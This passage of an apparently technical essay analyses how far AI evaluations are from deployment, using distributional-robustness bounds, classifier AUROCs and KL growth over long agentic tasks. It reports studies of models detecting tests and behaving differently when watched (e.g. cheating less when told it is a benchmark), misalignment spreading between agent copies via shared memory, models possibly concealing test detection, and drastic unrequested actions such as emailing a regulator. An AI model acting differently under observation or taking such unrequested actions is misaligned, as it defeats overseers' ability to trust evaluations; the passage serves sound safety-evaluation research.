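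Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, instead centre a Wasserstein ball on data that the deployed model has already influenced, and let the radius depend on the model. As they note, such data usually appear only after deployment, so the developer does not have the ball when deciding whether to release the model.

An analyst can bound the shift in advance by assuming that similar models cause similar distributions. Perdomo and colleagues call the map $\varepsilon$-sensitive if

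$$W(P_\theta,P_{\theta'}) \le \varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

If the new model's loss has Lipschitz constant $K$, the Lipschitz bound then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_{\theta'}}[\ell(\theta',Z)] \le \mathbb{E}_{P_\theta}[\ell(\theta',Z)] + K\varepsilon\,\|\theta'-\theta\|.$$

The first term on the right is the new model's risk on data from the old model's deployment, which the developer can estimate before release. With $K = 2$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a parameter change of 0.01, the model's influence adds at most one percentage point to the risk. The world may also change for other reasons, and by the triangle inequality the radius must allow for both sources of shift. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies the two together.

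The value of $\varepsilon$ describes how people and other systems respond, so inspecting the network cannot establish it. It may not be finite. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that thresholds can break the assumption. If a bank lends to everyone with a score above 600, a tiny change in the model can turn a refusal into a loan. An agent's choice of whether to open a connection is similarly abrupt.

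Repeated retraining can sometimes reach a stable model, which is already the best choice for the distribution it causes. Perdomo and colleagues prove this for smooth, strongly convex losses when the model's influence is small enough, and show that retraining may not converge if any one of these conditions is missing. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that retraining converges towards a stable direction even when the model's influence is strong, if the data contain a signal that persists through the changes and the retraining is suitably regularized.

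Neither result certifies that the loss will be low. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a model predicts a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With a fixed effect of 0.2 and a feedback effect of 0.2, retraining from zero gives parameters of 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching 0.25. The parameter with the lowest performative risk is 0.33. A developer usually has to try several models in the world or in a simulator to find such an optimum. Trying AI agents in the world may be dangerous, and Anthropic's experience shows why a simulator may mislead.

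### Systems that learn in use

Retraining at least produces separate versions that developers can test. A system that updates its weights while it serves users may have changed by the time the test results are in. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from users who object to its refusals. Most of them have legitimate reasons, so it gradually learns to refuse less often, and the original tests no longer describe its behaviour. When the article appeared, frontier models did not yet learn this way at scale.

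The article proposes drift bounds, which would keep a system within a measurable distance of its tested state and trigger a new evaluation if it moved too far. Suppose the loss in any fixed situation changes by at most $M$ per unit of change in the parameters. A system that moves by $\delta$ from its tested state can then increase its risk by at most

$$(M + K\varepsilon)\,\delta,$$

where $M$ accounts for the change in the model and $K\varepsilon$ for the change in its surroundings. If the tested risk is 1%, the limit is 2%, $M$ is 3 and $K\varepsilon$ is 1, the trigger should be at $\delta$ = 0.01/4 = 0.0025. For a large network, however, a proved value of $M$ would probably be too large to be useful, and the trigger would go off almost immediately.

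The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each update. This check would measure distance on relevant features of the model instead of its inputs. The Initiative acknowledges that researchers don't yet have mature methods for tracking such mechanisms as a network learns. Continuous testing is also risky because the system may learn from the tests how to pass them.

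A system can also change its behaviour while its weights stay fixed. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that a harmful goal might arise only in deployment, for example when an agent takes on an unusually ambitious task with more computing power. The goal could then spread to other copies through shared code, memory files or altered instructions. The paper cites a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X as an example of such spread. It considered a consistent, deliberate version quite unlikely for the models of the time, because they were not reliable or stealthy enough and planned poorly over long periods.

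Redwood Research thinks the absence of such spread among earlier models is reasonable evidence about the next deployment if the earlier deployments were representative of it, but that rising capability weakens this evidence. A bound on weight drift would not detect this kind of change. The analyst would have to treat the contents of shared memory as part of the situation and predict how the agents will rewrite them.

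## How far deployment lies from evaluation, and what a certificate says at that distance

A ball that contains the target distribution can still be too large to be useful. Suppose every situation an AI system meets in deployment could also come up in its tests, so that no divergence is infinite. If the proportions differ enough, a certificate with the necessary radius may still allow almost any failure rate. Yudkowsky expects a large gap between evaluation and deployment, and advocates of staged release hope to keep it small. Researchers have measured how well language models can tell tests from real use, which gives some evidence of the gap's size.

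In these measurements, a situation is a whole session with the model, $P$ is the distribution of sessions in evaluation, and $Q$ is the distribution of sessions in deployment.

### A classifier gives a lower bound on the distance

The total variation distance between evaluation and deployment limits how much the probability of any event can differ between them, including the event that a classifier labels a session as an evaluation. If a classifier gives that label to 80% of evaluation sessions and 30% of deployment sessions, the distance is at least 0.5, however the classifier works. A better classifier might show that the distance is larger.

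Classifiers usually return a score instead of a label, and researchers summarize their performance with the AUROC. Here the AUROC is the probability that a random evaluation session scores higher than a random deployment session, with ties counting as half. We write $A$ for the AUROC and $\delta$ for the total variation distance.

1. Pick a threshold. Let $x$ be the share of deployment sessions that score above it and $y$ the share of evaluation sessions that do. Then $y \le x + \delta$, and $y$ cannot exceed 1.
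2. Plot $y$ against $x$ for every threshold. The AUROC is the area under this curve.
3. The curve cannot enter the triangle above the line $y = x + \delta$. Two sides of this triangle have length $1-\delta$, so its area is $(1-\delta)^2/2$.

The AUROC is therefore at most $1 - (1-\delta)^2/2$, and rearranging gives

$$\delta \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{2(1-A)}.$$

An AUROC of 0.5 gives a bound of zero, and a perfect classifier gives a distance of 1.

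### How well models tell evaluation from deployment

For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 language models to tell the two kinds apart. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, and the share of answers that pointed to evaluation was the transcript's score. The lowest AUROC was 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, which implies a total variation distance between the two collections of at least $1-\sqrt{0.48} = 0.31$. The highest was 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6, which raises that lower bound to $1-\sqrt{0.22} = 0.53$. Allowing for sampling error at the 95% level lowers the AUROC of 0.89 to about 0.87, which still gives a distance of at least 0.49.

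Within each company's models, the newest one scored highest. Later measurements were higher still, but on a different kind of test. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, studied automated audits, in which one model invents a scenario, plays the user and simulates the tools, while the model under test responds. They showed a copy of the tested model one audit and one real conversation, and asked which was more realistic. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the audit in 2% of pairs and GPT-5.5 in 1%.

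The AUROC bound also applies to such comparisons. No judge of pairs can beat the best AUROC, because the best way to compare two transcripts is to score each by its likelihood ratio and rank them. Choosing correctly in 98% and 99% of pairs implies distances of at least 0.80 and 0.86, respectively. However, these figures come from only 20 real conversations, and a sample of that size has about a 5% chance (0.86²⁰) of missing a kind of conversation that makes up 14% of real use.

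Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried to make the audits more realistic. At every turn, the auditing model drafts four versions of its next move and revises each one twice with advice from a copy of the tested model. Another copy of the tested model then picks the version that looks most like deployment.

| Tested model | Audit picked as more realistic, before and after | Total variation at least, before and after |
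|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 0.55 → 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 0.80 → 0.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.86 → 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 0.47 → 0.32 |

The bounds fell for all four models, but this doesn't show that the distances fell as far. The method chooses moves that fool copies of the same model later used to test the result, and a different classifier might still separate the two distributions easily.

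An audit can become more "realistic" and easier to tell from deployment at the same time. In a related experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 already judged the audit more realistic than deployment in 66% of pairs, and a version of the method raised this to 83%. A judge that is wrong 83% of the time separates two distributions as well as one that is right 83% of the time, so the lower bound on the distance between audit and deployment rose from 0.18 to 0.42.

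Part of the gap comes from the tasks, since audits often involve high-stakes scenarios that are rare in everyday use. To remove this difference, Ahlqvist and colleagues started audits from the first messages of 50 real coding sessions and compared each audit with the session it came from. Even with the best single method, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 picked the real session in more than 80% of pairs, which implies a distance of at least 0.37.

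### What a certificate allows at these distances

Suppose a classifier can tell tests from deployment with the AUROC of 0.89 for the system that fails once in a million sessions under $P$. The total variation radius must then be at least 0.53 to cover deployment, so the certificate allows a failure rate of 53%.

If total variation is large, the other distances must be large too. Cauchy–Schwarz gives $\delta^2 \le 1-(1-H^2)^2$ for the Hellinger distance $H$, so $H$ is at least 0.39, and at 0.39 the Hellinger certificate allows about 28%. Pinsker's inequality puts the KL divergence at $2\delta^2 = 0.56$ nats or more, and at 0.56 nats the KL certificate allows about 5.7%.

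These conversions use only part of the information in the AUROC, and the true figures are worse. Give each session a rank between 0 and 1, equal to the share of evaluation sessions that look less like deployment than it does. The ranks of evaluation sessions run evenly from 0 to 1, and an AUROC of 0.89 means that the ranks of deployment sessions average 0.89. The dual for stability then gives the smallest KL divergence that can move the average of a uniform distribution from 0.5 to 0.89:

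$$\sup_{t\ge0}\Big\{0.89\,t - \log\frac{e^t-1}{t}\Big\} \approx 1.21 \text{ nats}.$$

At this radius, the KL certificate allows a failure rate of 11%. The table also gives the figures for the Hellinger distance and for a capped likelihood ratio.

| Ball | Smallest radius, from total variation | Allowed failure rate | Smallest radius, from the AUROC | Allowed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.53 | 53% | 0.53 | 53% |
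| Hellinger | 0.39 | 28% | 0.55 | 51% |
| KL | 0.56 nats | 5.7% | 1.21 nats | 11% |
| Capped likelihood ratio | 2.1 | 2.1 in a million | 4.5 | 4.5 in a million |

With the audits of Opus 4.8, the total variation certificate would allow at least 80%, and the KL certificate at least 25%.

The last row suggests that some certificates can still be useful at these distances. If no kind of session is more than 4.5 times as common in deployment as in testing, the failure rate can rise to at most 4.5 in a million, even though a classifier can tell the two apart with an AUROC of 0.89. But the classifier gives only a lower bound on the cap, so it cannot show that the true cap is as low as 4.5. That number would have to be justified on other grounds, and a single untested kind of situation in deployment would refute it.

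All these figures limit what a certificate can guarantee, but they don't predict how often the system will fail. A calculator gives the same answers in an exam as in a shop, even though an observer can easily tell the two settings apart. If a system likewise behaves the same way in evaluation and deployment, its failure rate in deployment may still be one in a million, even when its total variation certificate allows 53%.

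### Objections to the measured distances

The EvalDetectBench figures describe two collections of transcripts, one from evaluations and one from deployment. The deployment transcripts come from public sources, and Li and colleagues think they are unlikely to match any company's real traffic. Agentic sessions make up 24% of the evaluation transcripts (98 of 413) and 44% of the deployment ones (145 of 333). This difference alone means the total variation distance between the collections is at least 0.20. To find the distance for a particular certificate, a developer would have to compare its own traffic with the tests behind that certificate.

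Writing style may also distort the scores, because different models wrote the replies in the deployment transcripts. Li and colleagues had six models judge real sessions involving each of the six. Every judge rated the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like deployment. Which model wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variance in scores, even though all the sessions were real.

When Li and colleagues adjusted the scores for style, the AUROC rose by 0.03 to 0.07, so the mixture of styles in this collection had made tests harder to pick out rather than inflating the AUROC. An increase from 0.89 to 0.92, for example, would raise the lower bound on total variation from 0.53 to 0.60.

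A more basic objection is that a classifier can use features that have no effect on the system's behaviour, so the distance on the features that matter may be much smaller. The measured differences matter only if the system responds to them or the same action does more harm in deployment.

### Whether models respond to the difference

The evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested has grown stronger, though the size of the effect varies widely. A talk titled *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which a model's covert behaviour increased when researchers removed its reasoning about being in a test and decreased when they inserted such reasoning. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a similar result from an Anthropic system card, in which suppressing one internal representation of being tested moderately increased misaligned behaviour.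 In both cases, a certificate based on the original tests would start from too low a failure rate.

For Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites other experiments suggesting that how well a model detects tests can vary partly independently of how much that detection changes its behaviour. A high AUROC for detecting tests therefore does not establish that behaviour changes much.

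peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, compared two recent models on a task that tempts them to cheat. When the prompt stated that the task was part of a benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The post calls its results very tentative, and they come from one environment, chosen because it had been the most telling in earlier work. The experiment also told the models that they were in a test, so it doesn't show how they act when they have to work that out.

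Distance alone doesn't determine the change in risk, as the two models show. Suppose the share of sessions that a model takes for tests is 53 percentage points lower in deployment than in evaluation, and nothing else changes. Fable 5.2's cheating rate on this task would then be 0.53 × 27 = 14 points higher in deployment, and Fable 5.1's would be 2 points higher. The total variation certificate would allow a rise of 53 points for both.

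How a model interprets a test's purpose may also matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* studied how the small open model Qwen3-32B responds to requests that test its safeguards. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the request as a test of its abilities than when its reasoning treated it as a test of its limits. A single measure of test awareness would combine two states that have opposite effects on the failure rate.

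Developers sometimes use a model's remarks about being tested as evidence of how well their tests match deployment. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam, a language model, made such remarks about as often in safety tests as on deployment prompts, except in jailbreak tests. This is encouraging, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared internal signals of being tested with remarks about being tested in six open models. A linear classifier applied to the models' internal activity separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts gave no sign that the model knew it was being tested, and the correlation between the internal signal and such remarks never exceeded 0.19. An AUROC of 0.7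 implies a total variation distance of at least 0.23 between test and real prompts, and the remarks would have revealed little of that distance.

The published evidence for the strongest models is incomplete. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic's review of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. According to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on the model's behaviour, and correcting a measured failure rate would require both.

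The gap between tests and deployment can hide some failures and exaggerate others. When Ahlqvist and colleagues made their audits more realistic, misbehaviour increased in three of the four models but decreased in GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's misbehaviour in the ordinary audits consisted of drastic actions that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic audits no longer contained the extreme scenarios that prompted them. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests when they came up gradually within routine work. The audits had changed in content as well as in realism, so these results don't isolate the effect of recognizing a test.

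For a certificate, an upper bound on how much the system's behavior changes between tests and deployment would be more useful than a lower bound on the distance between them. If a system fails in 20% of deployment sessions and in no tests, its failures can be used to distinguish the two, with a difference in failure rate of 0.2. So if nobody as capable as the system can tell tests from deployment, the system can't behave very differently in them. A 2026 proposal would use skilled human testers to bound the difference in behavior this way.

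A total variation certificate adds less than one percentage point to the failure rate only if every possible classifier separates evaluation from deployment with an AUROC below 0.51. Even for a single classifier that is only guessing, an analyst needs about 13,500 sessions each from evaluation and deployment to show with 95% confidence that the rate at which it labels sessions "deployment" differs between the two by less than a percentage point. A model used as the classifier might also hide its ability to tell them apart, and Li and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether models answer such questions honestly.

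### How the distance grows with the length of a task

Small differences between evaluation and deployment add up when a system works through a task in many steps. Let $z_t$ be what happens at step $t$ and $z_{<t}$ everything before it. The chain rule for KL divergence states that, for a task of $T$ steps,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(z_t\mid z_{<t})\,\big\|\,P(z_t\mid z_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

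No term in the sum is negative, so a full task is at least as far from its tests as its opening steps are. A shift of 0.01 nats is small, about the same as the payment tool caused in the invented agent's share of irreversible actions, but at 0.01 nats per step, 1,000 steps add up to 10 nats.

Suppose the system fails on one in a million tasks under $P$, regardless of task length. At 0.01 nats per step, the KL certificate bounds the failure rate at 1.2% for tasks of 10 steps, 9.5% for 100 steps and about 76% for 1,000 steps. Beyond about 1,380 steps, the certificate is vacuous.

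AI agents already work on tasks of this length. Claude Mythos 5, for example, took almost 1,900 actions in one run. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. At one action every 30 seconds, that would be 3,600 actions. To keep the total shift at 0.1 nats over that many actions, the average shift per action would have to be below 0.00003 nats.

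The divergence need not grow at a constant rate. A difference in the opening instructions adds to it once, whereas a simulator that answers slightly differently from the real world adds to it at every exchange. Ahlqvist and colleagues' results suggest that some growth occurs. They let the auditing model continue for up to 235 turns, spread over several branches, instead of 30. The branches they selected were on average three to five times as long as ordinary audits. For Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, even the most realistic branches were no more convincing than ordinary audits, and Ahlqvist and colleagues think the extra length could be the reason.

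An analyst can get a somewhat tighter bound by giving each step its own ball of 0.01 nats instead of one ball of 10 nats for the whole task. The opponent then can't concentrate the shift allowed across many steps into one. If the chance of failure under $P$ is one in a billion at every step, the worst-case chance is about 0.00079 per step, and over 1,000 steps it is 1 − (1 − 0.00079)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 55%. The bound holds only if the shift stays within 0.01 nats after every possible history, including histories that never came up in testing.
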